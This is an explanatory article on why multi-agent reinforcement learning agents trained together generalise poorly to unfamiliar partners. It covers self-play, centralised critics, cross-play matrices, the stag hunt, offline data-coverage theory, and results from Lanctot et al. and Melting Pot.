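# Why agents trained together meet too few kinds of partner, and how that limits generalisation

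## How agents are trained together and tested with strangers

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent is a program that receives observations, chooses actions and collects numerical rewards. It chooses actions according to a rule called its policy, and it learns by adjusting this policy to increase its rewards. Researchers use this approach for board and video games, fleets of warehouse robots, autonomous driving and automated trading.

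Developers usually train all the agents in one run and then test them with the same partners. Once deployed, agents may have to work with partners they have never met. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give the example of autonomous cars from several firms, which have to deal with one another in traffic every day. Agents that score well with their training partners often fail with strangers, and researchers disagree about why. Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *RPM*, attribute this to agents improving at the same pace, which leaves too little variety in the data they learn from. Other explanations are too few situations in training, the objective that training maximises, or a lack of general competence.

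### The shared environment

The usual mathematical model is the Markov game, or stochastic game. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions and a reward function for each agent, the probability of starting in each state, and the probabilities of moving between states. At each step, the environment is in a state $s$ and all agents choose their actions at the same time. The state and the joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ determine the probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$ of each possible next state $s'$. Each agent then receives a reward, and the cycle repeats until the episode ends.

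In a plain Markov game, every agent observes the whole state. In many tasks, though, an agent sees only part of it, such as the few metres covered by a robot's camera. The model then includes a separate observation for each agent, and the policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ gives the probability that agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ given $h_i$, the history of its own observations. Each agent is trained to maximise its expected return, the average of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$ over episodes. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

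Albrecht and colleagues use a small foraging task as an example. Two agents of skill level 1 start in the top corners of an 11-by-11 grid. Two items lie near the middle: a level-1 item, which either agent can collect alone, and a level-2 item, which they can collect only together. The best joint policy (one policy per agent) takes 13 steps. The agent on the right walks to the level-2 item and waits, while the other collects the level-1 item and then joins it.

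Rewards in a Markov game can set agents against each other, give them partly different interests, or be identical for all. When rewards are identical and each agent has only a partial view, the model is called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. A single number then gives the whole team's score. This is $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$, the expected return when policy $\pi^1$ controls the first agent and $\pi^2$ the second. Most work on cooperating with strangers uses this setting, which has the practical advantage that conflicting interests cannot explain a pair's low score.

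A convention is one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only if all partners use the same one. If the foraging grid were perfectly symmetrical, for example, either agent could wait at the level-2 item while the other did the fetching, and each division of labour would be a convention. Hu and colleagues reduce the problem to ten identical levers. Two players each pick a lever without communicating, and earn 1 point if they pick the same one and nothing otherwise. A pair that trains together can settle on a lever and earn 1 point every time. Two players who haven't trained together have a one-in-ten chance of matching, so their expected return is 0.1.

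### Independent learning

A team could learn as one agent, with a single policy that picks everyone's actions, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. With six actions each, three foragers have 216 joint actions and five have 7,776. The central policy also needs a working connection to every agent. In independent learning, each agent instead runs a single-agent algorithm on its own observations, actions and rewards, and treats the other agents as part of its environment.

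For agent $i$, the probability of the next state is then

$$T_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s),$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of everyone else. The partners' policies sit inside the agent's environment. As they learn, that environment changes, even though the rules of the game stay the same. This is the problem of non-stationarity, and it removes the usual guarantees that learning will converge.

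Independent PPO (IPPO) is a common modern version. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, built it from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular single-agent algorithm. Each agent has an actor, the neural network that holds its policy, and a critic, a network that estimates the return still to come, $V(h_i)$. The agents play some episodes with their current policies. At each step the algorithm compares the outcome with the critic's estimate, $\delta = r + \gamma V(h_i') - V(h_i)$, where $h_i'$ is the history one step later, and combines these errors over several steps into an advantage $A_i$. A positive advantage means that the action turned out better than expected, and training makes such actions more probable. To keep each update small, PPO maximises

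$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.2. An action with probability 0.30 and a positive advantage therefore gains nothing from rising past 0.36 in that update. The agents then play again with their new policies, and the process repeats.

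Without clipping, IPPO performed poorly on six maps of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small team battles against the game's built-in AI, and a lower learning rate did not make up the difference. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suspect that clipping reduces the non-stationarity, for instance by suppressing updates that would severely harm performance.

PPO trains only on recent episodes, so its data reflects roughly how an agent's partners currently behave. Q-learning algorithms, which learn the value of each action, often keep past episodes in a replay buffer. Albrecht and colleagues treat the outdated partner behaviour in this buffer as a problem. For example, a chess agent may keep learning from games in which a weak opening worked, long after its opponent has found the reply. One remedy they mention is a smaller buffer.

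### Centralised training with decentralised execution

In a simulator, agents can share information during training, and centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) takes advantage of this. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, notes that CTDE has never been formally defined, and applies the term to any training that uses information or coordination the agents will lack when they act. This can include the other agents' policies, network weights or a joint estimate of value.

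*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) describes multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), which differs from IPPO only in its critic. MAPPO's critic takes global information as input, while IPPO's takes only one agent's observations. The critic is used only to help compute the training updates, so the trained agents can act without it. The critic's inputs vary between implementations. Yu and colleagues combine global and agent-specific information, while the version that Qiu and colleagues used as a baseline takes the observations and actions of all agents.

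| | IPPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the policy | The agent's own observations | The agent's own observations |
| Input to the critic, in training only | The agent's own observations | Information about all agents, or the full state |
| Reward | One team reward | One team reward |
| Network weights | Usually one set for all agents of the same kind | Usually one set for all agents of the same kind |
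| Training partners | The other agents in the same run | The other agents in the same run |

Only the second row differs. A centralised critic gives better-informed estimates of how well the current team is doing, but it does not add new partners.

Value decomposition is another large family of CTDE methods. Each agent learns a utility function over its own observations and actions, and training fits a combination of these utilities to the team's return. Value decomposition networks (VDN) add the utilities, while QMIX combines them with a mixing network whose joint value rises whenever any one agent's utility rises. In both methods, if each agent chooses the action with its own highest utility, the team takes the joint action with the highest estimated value without needing central information.

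The centralised critic often makes little difference to scores. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues reported IPPO far ahead on some hard StarCraft maps, with a win rate of 80% on the map "corridor" against 0% in early published MAPPO results. In later runs by Yu and colleagues, both methods won at least 98% of games on that map and performed much alike on most others. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, the methods scored about the same with two players (MAPPO averaged 23.89 and IPPO 24.00), but MAPPO did better with five (23.04 against 20.75). Amato (2024), in *A First Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, attributes the frequent near-ties to the way supposedly decentralised training is typically done, with all the agents using the same algorithm and updating at the same time on joint data. All these scores come from agents playing with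 the partners they trained with, so they don't show how well the agents would play with strangers.

### Self-play and parameter sharing

In self-play, agents learn by playing with one another or with copies of themselves. For two players with a shared reward, Hu and colleagues write the objective as

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi^1, \pi^2).$$

Both policies in the formula belong to the same joint policy $\pi$, so it includes no outside partner. Albrecht and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "self-play". In "algorithm self-play", all agents run the same learning algorithm but may end up with different policies. In "policy self-play", a single policy plays against itself, as in TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the 1990s.

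Researchers normally run IPPO and MAPPO as algorithm self-play, meaning that all agents learn with the same algorithm. Independent learning would allow each agent to use a different algorithm, but almost everyone assumes that they all use the same one.

Parameter sharing moves both methods towards policy self-play, because all agents use one set of network weights and every agent's experience updates it. In a foraging test by Albrecht and colleagues, agents with shared weights reached about the same final return as agents with separate ones, in fewer steps. Sharing suits tasks in which the best policy is the same for every agent. Where agents need different roles, programmers can add each agent's number to its observations so that one network can produce several behaviours, though in practice the number may not be enough. Sharing weights also sharply reduces the variety of partners an agent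 meets. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) points out that an agent in such a team is trained with itself as its partner.

Weight sharing also makes the two training schemes harder to tell apart. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call their IPPO independent learning, although its agents share weights. Amato classes the same algorithm as CTDE because the agents have to share networks during training. A result about "independent learners" may therefore come from a single network controlling several agents.

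### The cross-play matrix

Researchers measure how much agents depend on their training partners by repeating the training several times and then swapping partners between runs. The runs normally use the same code and differ only in the random seed, the number that determines the initial network weights and the random events during training.

In an invented example, three training runs, A, B and C, use a two-player game with a shared reward and a maximum of 20 points. Each run produces one policy for seat 1 and one for seat 2. Pairing every seat-1 policy with every seat-2 policy gives nine teams, and the table below shows each team's average return over many episodes.

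| Seat 1 ↓ / Seat 2 → | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 18 | 4 | 15 |
| **B** | 6 | 20 | 4 |
| **C** | 14 | 5 | 19 |

The diagonal cells hold teams that trained together, and the other six hold strangers. In the notation of Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, the cell in row $i$ and column $j$ is $J(\pi_i^1, \pi_j^2)$. The self-play score is the mean of the diagonal, the cross-play score is the mean of everything off it, and the cross-play gap is the first minus the second:

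- self-play score: $(18 + 20 + 19)/3 = 19$
- cross-play score: $(4 + 15 + 6 + 4 + 14 + 5)/6 = 8$
- cross-play gap: $19 - 8 = 11$

The agents earn 19 points with their own partners but only 8, on average, with someone else's, though no pair of strangers in the table scores close to 8. A and C score 15 and 14 together, while B does badly with both, as one would expect if A and C had learned similar conventions and B a different one. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses such patterns to group agents. Its similarity score divides the sum of a pair's two cross-play returns by the sum of their two self-play returns. For A and C this gives $(15 + 14)/(18 + 19) = 0.78$; for A and B it gives 0.26, and for B and C 0.23. The method caps the score at 1, because strangers occasionally earn more together than with their own partners.

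The two cells for the same pair of runs can differ, since the seats can involve different jobs. B in seat 1 with A in seat 2 earns 6, and the reverse arrangement earns 4. Wolski and colleagues average the two to get the pair's score.

A small gap can also mean that the agents learned nothing. Three runs that had learned nothing would fill the table with zeros, so the gap would be zero. In their experiments on Yokai, a cooperative benchmark game, Wolski and colleagues trained 22 variants of one method, with eight seeds each. To guard against this problem, they discarded the 11 variants whose self-play score fell below 5.

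Matrices in actual studies are often much larger than three by three. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* trained ten models with each of three algorithms and ran all 900 pairings for 10,000 games each. Even with a matrix this large, the meaning of the scores is unsettled, because it is debatable how well an agent trained with the same code but a different random seed represents a true stranger.

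### New partners, new environments and new teammates

Testing an agent with a new partner changes only the other policy, while the map and rules stay the same. This differs from testing in a new environment, such as an unfamiliar map, where even agents that trained together may do poorly. Some experiments change both at once. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) pairs agents from different training methods on layouts they have not seen before, so a low score could be due to either the partner or the layout.

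Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with a partner never met in training, with no practice together. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) sets out the strict version, in which the parties agree on a learning rule, train separately without agreeing even on random seeds, and meet only in cross-play. Ad hoc teamwork is an older problem that does not assume the partner has also prepared for strangers. It usually lets the agent learn about its teammates during play, as when a robot joins an existing football team.

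## The case that training at the same pace narrows the data

In *RPM*, Qiu and colleagues want to train agents that can deal with unfamiliar policies in a familiar environment. They reason that the training data should cover as many kinds of interaction as possible, so that some of it resembles what the agents meet later. In their view, neither independent learning nor CTDE can supply this variety, because "the agents' policies are trained at the same pace". They give this claim only one sentence before turning to their remedy, a ranked memory of stored policies, but the reasoning behind it follows from how the algorithms work.

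### From the update to the data

Take two agents that have both had $k$ updates and now play a batch of episodes with their current policies, $\pi_1^k$ and $\pi_2^k$. If both observe the full state, the share of the batch in which the state is $s$ and the agents choose $a_1$ and $a_2$ is, on average,

$$d^k(s, a_1, a_2) = d^k(s)\, \pi_1^k(a_1 \mid s)\, \pi_2^k(a_2 \mid s),$$

where $d^k(s)$ is the share of time that this particular pair spends in state $s$. Training adjusts both policies on this batch. PPO then discards it, and the next batch comes from $\pi_1^{k+1}$ and $\pi_2^{k+1}$.

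Each factor can leave a gap in the data. If the partner never chooses $a_2$ in state $s$, the batch contains no examples of responding to it there. If the pair never reaches $s$, neither agent gets any practice in that state. At update $k$, agent 1 therefore learns to act alongside $\pi_2^k$, a partner with exactly as much training as agent 1. Same-pace training here means that all agents update together, so each meets the others only at its own stage of learning.

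### Partner mixtures as weights

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent's training partners as a list of weights. The partner's policies stand in a row from oldest to newest, and the last place belongs to the policy that the partner is still learning. Each weight is the probability of drawing that policy for an episode. Several older algorithms then differ only in their weights. With three finished policies and one in progress, they look like this:

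| Method | Weights | Partner in an episode |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | (0, 0, 0, 1) | The policy still in progress |
| Iterated best response | (0, 0, 1, 0) | The newest finished policy |
| Fictitious play | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0) | Any finished policy, with equal probability |

A best response is the policy that earns the most reward against a given partner or mixture of partners. An independent learner keeps adjusting towards the best response to a single, changing policy. Suppose that only the oldest policy in the row ever blocked a doorway. Under fictitious play, the learner would face a blocked doorway in a third of its episodes, but under independent learning it would never face one and could lose any skill it once had at getting past.

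Lanctot and colleagues warn that independent learners can overfit to the other agents' policies. Their general method, policy-space response oracles, trains each new policy against a weighted mixture of earlier ones, but they point out that a mixture can have gaps too. An older algorithm, double oracle, trains each new policy against an equilibrium of the policies found so far, so the resulting policies may fail in parts of the game that no equilibrium strategy reaches. Adding more partners doesn't fill such gaps in the data if they all avoid the same situations.

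### What a centralised critic changes

CTDE might seem to escape the problem, since a centralised critic takes in the observations and actions of every agent. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what this extra information does to the updates. Write $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$ for the return that an individual critic predicts from agent $i$'s own history and action, and $Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$ for the prediction of a centralised critic that has everyone's. If both critics are accurate,

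$$Q_i(h_i, a_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i\,\big].$$

The individual value is the centralised value averaged over what the other agents have observed and done, weighted by how likely each case is under the current joint policy. An individual critic takes this average as it learns. With a centralised critic, the averaging happens when the algorithm computes the policy update from a batch of episodes, but the expected update is the same.

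Lyu and colleagues illustrate the result with the Climb Game, in which two agents each pick one of three actions and share the reward:

| Agent 1 ↓ / Agent 2 → | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1$ | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| $u_2$ | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| $u_3$ | 0 | 6 | 5 |

If agent 2 still picks at random, agent 1 can expect −6.3 from $u_1$, −7.7 from $u_2$ and 3.7 from $u_3$. Training pushes agent 1 away from $u_1$ and towards $u_3$, even if an accurate centralised critic assigns the correct value of 11 to $(u_1, u_1)$, because the update weights each entry by how often agent 2 currently picks that column. Similarly, a centralised critic may have a good estimate of what would happen if the partner acted as a stranger might, but that estimate has almost no influence on the policy while the partner almost never acts that way.

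The theorem concerns coordination within a team and assumes accurate critics, which are an idealisation. Lyu and colleagues show that a critic that uses only the state can bias the updates when agents have partial views, though they found no significant performance gap on most benchmark tasks. The argument that training at the same pace narrows the data does not depend on these assumptions, because any critic evaluates only episodes that the current policies have produced.

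Another well-known CTDE method, MADDPG, supports this reading. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method, which gives the critic every agent's action. Once all the actions are known, the probabilities of the next state no longer depend on anyone's policy, so the critic's learning problem is no longer non-stationary. But the episodes still come from the agents' own play. Lowe and colleagues caution that agents in competitive settings can overfit to their competitors and fail when those competitors change strategy. To address this, they separately had each agent train several sub-policies and use one, picked at random, in each episode.

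### Weak partners early in training

By the end of training, an agent has played with partners of every skill level, because they start out unskilled and improve. But the agent improves at the same pace, so it played with beginners while it was still a beginner itself.

Suppose skill has ten levels. Two agents have 100 possible pairings of levels, and strict same-pace training covers only the ten in which both agents are at the same level, so a level-10 agent never plays with a level-2 partner. With three agents, it covers only ten of 1,000 combinations.

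The missing pairings call for different behaviour. In the foraging game described earlier, a skilled agent walks to the level-2 item and waits for its partner to help collect it. If the partner is a beginner that wanders about, the wait may last the whole episode, and the skilled agent would do better to fetch the level-1 item alone. Its partner wandered just as much early in training, but the agent itself could not yet reliably find either item, so those episodes contain little information about what a competent forager should do.

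Real training is less orderly than the ten-level picture, because agents that are updated together don't always improve at the same pace. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained simulated ants and humanoids in contests such as sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. When agents trained only against the newest version of their opponent, one of them pulled ahead early and the other could not recover.

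However, uneven progress adds little variety. If each agent rises one level at a time and never falls back, a run that takes both from level 1 to level 10 visits at most 19 of the 100 pairings, whichever agent leads. A single run follows one path through the grid, and that path is shortest when the agents progress at the same pace. This suggests that the claim by Qiu and colleagues can be broadened, and that the data are narrow because they come from one path, whether or not the agents keep level.

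The argument leaves out a benefit of training at the same pace. Bansal and colleagues describe an opponent of comparable strength as a natural curriculum because it provides a suitable challenge at every stage. They still got more stable training and more robust policies by drawing opponents at random from older versions.

A replay buffer keeps old episodes in use, but the partner policies behind it follow "a single, one-dimensional trajectory" through the space of possible policies, according to *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues, 2017). Each old episode also records the learner's own play from the same early stage of training. Q-learning can still use these episodes, because it can estimate the value of actions that its current policy would not choose.

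In experiments with StarCraft battles, agents trained with a buffer of old episodes outperformed agents trained without one, even though the buffer mixed partners from different stages of training. Labelling each observation with the training iteration and the current rate of random actions helped simple networks considerably. Networks with a memory of the episode needed the labels less, because they could infer the stage of training from how random their teammates' moves appeared. Old episodes can thus teach an agent to tell weak partners from strong ones and adjust to them. However, the buffer lacks the states that arise only when a skilled agent plays with a weak one.

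Narrow recent data can harm agents even when their partners are familiar. The training schedule cut the share of random actions from 100% to 2% over the first 1,500 of 2,500 episodes. Foerster and colleagues report that the agents without a buffer then overfitted to their usual play. When a rare random action took them into an unusual situation, their value estimates for it were out of date, which could damage the policy further.

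### A stag hunt

Qiu and colleagues illustrate the danger with a stag hunt. In a version with simple numbers, two hunters who both hunt stag earn 4 each. A hunter who hunts stag alone earns 0, and hunting hare earns 3 whatever the partner does. If the partner hunts stag with probability $p$, hunting stag earns $4p$ on average, which is more than hare earns only when $p$ is above three quarters. A hunter who can see where the partner is heading should do the same.

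Now suppose that training has brought both hunters to choose stag 99% of the time and hare 1% of the time. If these choices are independent, 10,000 episodes will contain about:

| Learner ↓ / Partner → | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 9,801 episodes, learner earns 4 | 99 episodes, learner earns 0 |
| **Hare** | 99 episodes, learner earns 3 | 1 episode, learner earns 3 |

Only 100 episodes involve a hare-hunting partner, and the learner tries the right response in only one of them. The other 99 teach it very little, because an accurate critic already predicts a return of about 0.03 when the partner heads for the hare, and the actual return of 0 is barely lower.

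The size of the learning signal can be worked out. Let $q$ be the probability that the partner hunts hare, and $x$ the probability that the learner then hunts hare too. These episodes contribute $3qx$ to the expected return. If the learner's preference for hare in this situation is a number $\theta$, with $x = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta}\, 3qx = 3q\,x(1-x).$$

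When both hunters choose at random, $q$ and $x$ are 0.5 and the gradient is 0.375. When $q$ and $x$ are both 0.01, the gradient is about 0.0003, more than 1,200 times smaller. It never reaches zero, so enough training would in principle teach the response. In a neural network, though, the other 99% of episodes, in which stag is the better choice, also update the same weights, and those updates may outweigh this small gradient.

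With these payoffs, hunters who start out choosing at random would not learn to hunt stag. At $p = 0.5$, stag earns 2 and hare earns 3, so training pushes both towards hare. The data then narrow to hare hunting, and the learner rarely meets a committed stag hunter. The illustration in *RPM* pairs an agent trained to hunt stag with a selfish hare hunter. In its Stag Hunt test, one agent instead plays with seven others pre-trained to play stag, and the best policy is to play stag as well. The argument covers both cases, but the test checks only the second.

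### The parallel with fixed datasets

Research on offline learning, where an algorithm must learn from a fixed dataset, has produced exact results about how much data a game requires. The goal is usually a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy in which no agent can get more reward by changing only its own policy. A dataset covers a joint policy if every combination of state and actions that occurs under that policy has some chance of appearing in the data. With a single agent, data that cover the best policy are enough to learn a good one.

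Cui and Du (2022) proved in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* that the equivalent condition fails for two players with opposed interests. Their proof uses two small games that differ in one cell. The first player picks the row and wants a high number, while the second picks the column and wants a low one.

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| $a_2$ | 0 in game 1, 1 in game 2 | 0.75 |

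In game 1 the equilibrium is $(a_1, b_1)$, because the first player would drop from 0.25 to 0 by switching rows and the second would concede 0.5 by switching columns. In game 2 the equilibrium is $(a_2, b_2)$. Suppose the dataset covers every cell except $(a_2, b_1)$. It includes the equilibrium of each game and lacks only the outcome of one player switching away from it. Yet the dataset fits both games equally well, however many episodes it holds, so any algorithm must give the same answer for both. The best compromise is for each player to choose each action half the time, which leaves the players a combined 0.25 to gain by switching in either game.

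Cui and Du also found that the data must contain the equilibrium and every case in which one player keeps to it while the other does anything else. They call this condition unilateral concentration, though later papers usually call it unilateral coverage. They proved that it is sufficient for two-player zero-sum games, and necessary in the sense that no weaker condition works for all such games.

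Their January 2022 paper is the original source. Zhong, Xiong and colleagues (2022) followed in February with *Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration*, which gives a closely related result for games whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features. Each paper describes the other as concurrent work. However, *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) cites only the February paper for the zero-sum case.

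Zhang, Bai and Jiang (2023), in *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation*, show that the condition is unavoidable only in the worst case, and that data on selected deviations suffice in some games. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extend it to learning from preferences between recorded episodes. In their experiments, which included the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, adding trivial play to expert demonstrations significantly improved the results. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) calls checking the condition circular, because one must already know the equilibrium to tell whether the data are good enough to find it.

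Imitation learning is an even closer parallel to a finished self-play pair. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any algorithm that learns only from recordings of equilibrium play, there is a game in which its distance from equilibrium stays constant, even if it has infinite data and knows the rules of the game. An opponent can deviate into states that are not in the recordings, where the algorithm has nothing to imitate.

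The parallel is imperfect because self-play agents collect their own data and sometimes act at random, so single deviations do occur. In the stag hunt above, each kind of single deviation makes up about 1% of episodes. That counts as coverage, but such rare deviations increase the amount of data needed. The error bound of Cui and Du grows with $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $n$ is the number of samples and $C$ measures how much rarer the necessary situations are in the data than under the policies that the data must cover. A deviation that makes up 1% of the data gives a $C$ of about 100, so by this bound the same accuracy takes about 100 times as much data as it would if every episode showed that deviation.

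However, coping with strangers can require more than unilateral coverage. To confirm that hunting stag together is an equilibrium, an algorithm needs data from three of the four cells in the stag hunt table. It doesn't need the cell in which both agents hunt hare, but an agent needs that cell to learn how to respond to a hare hunter. One episode in 10,000 falls in that cell.

### What the argument assumes

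One assumption behind the argument is that agents learn little about one kind of partner from playing with another. But a neural network may respond sensibly to unfamiliar behaviour that resembles something in its data, and we cannot tell how often this happens by counting pairings. A second assumption is that an agent's performance depends on its partner. In two of the gridworld games that Lanctot and colleagues tested, separately trained agents performed almost as well when paired with each other as with their training partners, presumably because those games did not require coordination.

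Training at the same pace explains some failures better than others. In the ten-lever game from the previous section, two players score only if they pick the same lever. A pair that settles on lever 3 will have drifted towards it during training. Pairing the finished agent with an older version of its partner would break the shared pace, but the older version would only pick lever 3 less reliably. The agent would still have almost no experience with a player committed to lever 7, who may be just as skilled. Its failure with that player can be explained by narrow data, but not by the partners having learned at the same speed.

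Qiu and colleagues did not test the effect of pace alone, for example by slowing down one agent's training while still pairing the newest versions. Their method replaces agents' current policies with stored ones of different ranks, which changes the partners' skill and the range of their behaviour at the same time. If the method improves results with strangers, that is evidence that more varied partners help, but it does not show whether the shared pace had made partners too similar.

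## How much co-trained agents lose with unfamiliar partners

In 2017, Lanctot and colleagues measured how much agents lose with unfamiliar partners by pairing independent learners from separate training runs. Depending on the game, the agents lost between almost none and more than 70% of their reward. Later tests used larger groups and unfamiliar partners designed to behave differently.

### Swapping partners between runs

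Lanctot and colleagues built a cross-play matrix, which they call a joint-policy correlation matrix, from repeated runs of the same two-player training. The two agents in a run had separate networks and shared no weights. Each pair played 100 episodes, and each cell holds the average of the two players' combined reward. From this matrix the researchers computed the average proportional loss:

$$R_- = \frac{\bar{D} - \bar{O}}{\bar{D}}$$

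Here $\bar{D}$ is the average of the diagonal and $\bar{O}$ is the average of all other cells, so the loss is the cross-play gap divided by the self-play score. In the invented three-run example from the first section, this loss is 11/19, or 58%.

The agents played three games on small grid maps. In Laser Tag, an agent earns a point by hitting its opponent twice with a light beam, which sends the opponent back to a starting position. In Gathering, agents collect apples that grow back at a fixed rate. In Pathfind, each agent has its own destination, and both earn a point once both have arrived.

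| Game and map | Trained together ($\bar{D}$) | Trained in separate runs ($\bar{O}$) | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser Tag, small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Laser Tag, small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% |
| Laser Tag, small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

The two averages printed for small3 actually give a loss of 60.7%. The agents learned with the Reactor algorithm, but Lanctot and colleagues noticed similar effects with DQN, a standard form of Q-learning. They cut the loss on small4 to 15.0% with their own method, which trains agents against mixtures of stored policies.

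Agents in Laser Tag lose no points when they are hit, so a pair's combined reward is the number of tags they make. On small4, two agents from the same run made about 20 tags per episode between them, while two from different runs made fewer than six. This drop in combined reward doesn't show which of two strangers would win a match.

The loss grew with the size of the map. The agents can see almost everything on small2, but on the larger maps they more often have to act without seeing each other. Lanctot and colleagues link the growing loss to this reduced visibility. That would make sense if agents make up for what they cannot see with expectations learned from one particular partner. However, map size and visibility changed together across only three maps, so the test cannot separate their effects.

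The formula helps explain why some games show no loss. Suppose a pair's return is $f_i + g_j$, where $f_i$ depends only on the first player's policy and $g_j$ only on the second's. Each policy counts equally in the diagonal and off-diagonal averages, so both equal $\bar{f} + \bar{g}$ and the loss is zero, even if some policies are much better than others. $R_-$ can differ from zero only if the return also depends on the particular combination of policies. Gathering and Pathfind seem close to the additive case, because an agent can walk to an apple or a destination in much the same way whoever else is on the map.

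The loss can be near zero even when one of the agents is worse off. If a stranger in Gathering takes apples that the other agent would have eaten, the combined reward stays the same. For games with more players or unequal roles, Lanctot and colleagues define a separate loss for each player, which could reveal when one player gains at another's expense. But the number of possible teams grows quickly. Five runs of a four-player game give 625 teams, of which only five trained together.

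### A familiar world with unfamiliar company

The strangers in the 2017 test shared their code and rewards and differed only by random seed. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) instead trained strangers to have particular habits. Each of their test scenarios combines a substrate (the physical part of a game, including its map and rules) with a background population (the other agents in the test). Developers may train their agents on the substrate as much as they like, but never with the background population.

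The researchers trained the background agents, or bots, with special rewards for a chosen behaviour. For more complicated habits, they linked several learned behaviours with short scripts. In the substrate Clean Up, for example, players harvest berries that stop growing if a river gets too dirty. Everyone benefits from a clean river, but players earn their reward by harvesting. One bot cleans only when other players do.

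The agents under test are called focal agents. In "resident" scenarios they outnumber the bots, which usually tests whether the group keeps cooperating when a few bots join. In "visitor" scenarios the bots are in the majority, and a focal agent may have to work out their conventions without further training. A third kind of scenario has no bots and fills every place with copies of one focal agent. The algorithm OPRE did well in most scenarios of one chemistry game but badly in the one without bots, because some of its agents had learned specialised jobs and relied on others to do the rest.

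A scenario's score depends only on $R$, the average return of the focal agents:

$$\text{score} = \frac{R - R_{\text{worst}}}{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{worst}}}$$

The worst agent is usually one that acts at random, and the best is usually an "exploiter", which trained directly on the test scenario. The score therefore measures how well agents do with unfamiliar partners. Finding out how much they have lost requires comparing that score with their results in training.

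For each of 21 substrates, Leibo and colleagues trained one agent per player, with up to 16 players. Every agent took part in every episode for a billion steps, which is the simplest form of same-pace training. They note that such a group can do well in the tests only if its agents, playing with each other, have adequately explored behaviour similar to the bots'. This is the previous section's argument about data, made a year before *RPM*.

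Melting Pot tested two general-purpose algorithms, A3C and V-MPO, and one designed for multi-agent problems, OPRE. V-MPO had the highest average score, mainly because it did well in competitive games. Agents often scored well in training but poorly in the test scenarios. In Capture the Flag and an eight-player version of rock-paper-scissors, all three algorithms scored far below the exploiters, which were trained directly on the test scenarios. Scores were also poor in Collaborative Cooking, but agents there did no better than random even with their training partners, so those scores don't show how much agents lose with unfamiliar ones.

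In a few competitive scenarios, the agents that had trained together did better against the bots than the exploiters, which had trained against those bots directly. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the gentler curriculum of self-play, in which opponents improve at the same pace as the agent, while the bots were strong from the start.

### Shared rewards and exploitable agents

Leibo and colleagues also trained a "prosocial" version of each algorithm, in which the agents share their rewards and so maximise the group's average return. Prosocial agents generally did worse in the test scenarios than agents trained on individual rewards.

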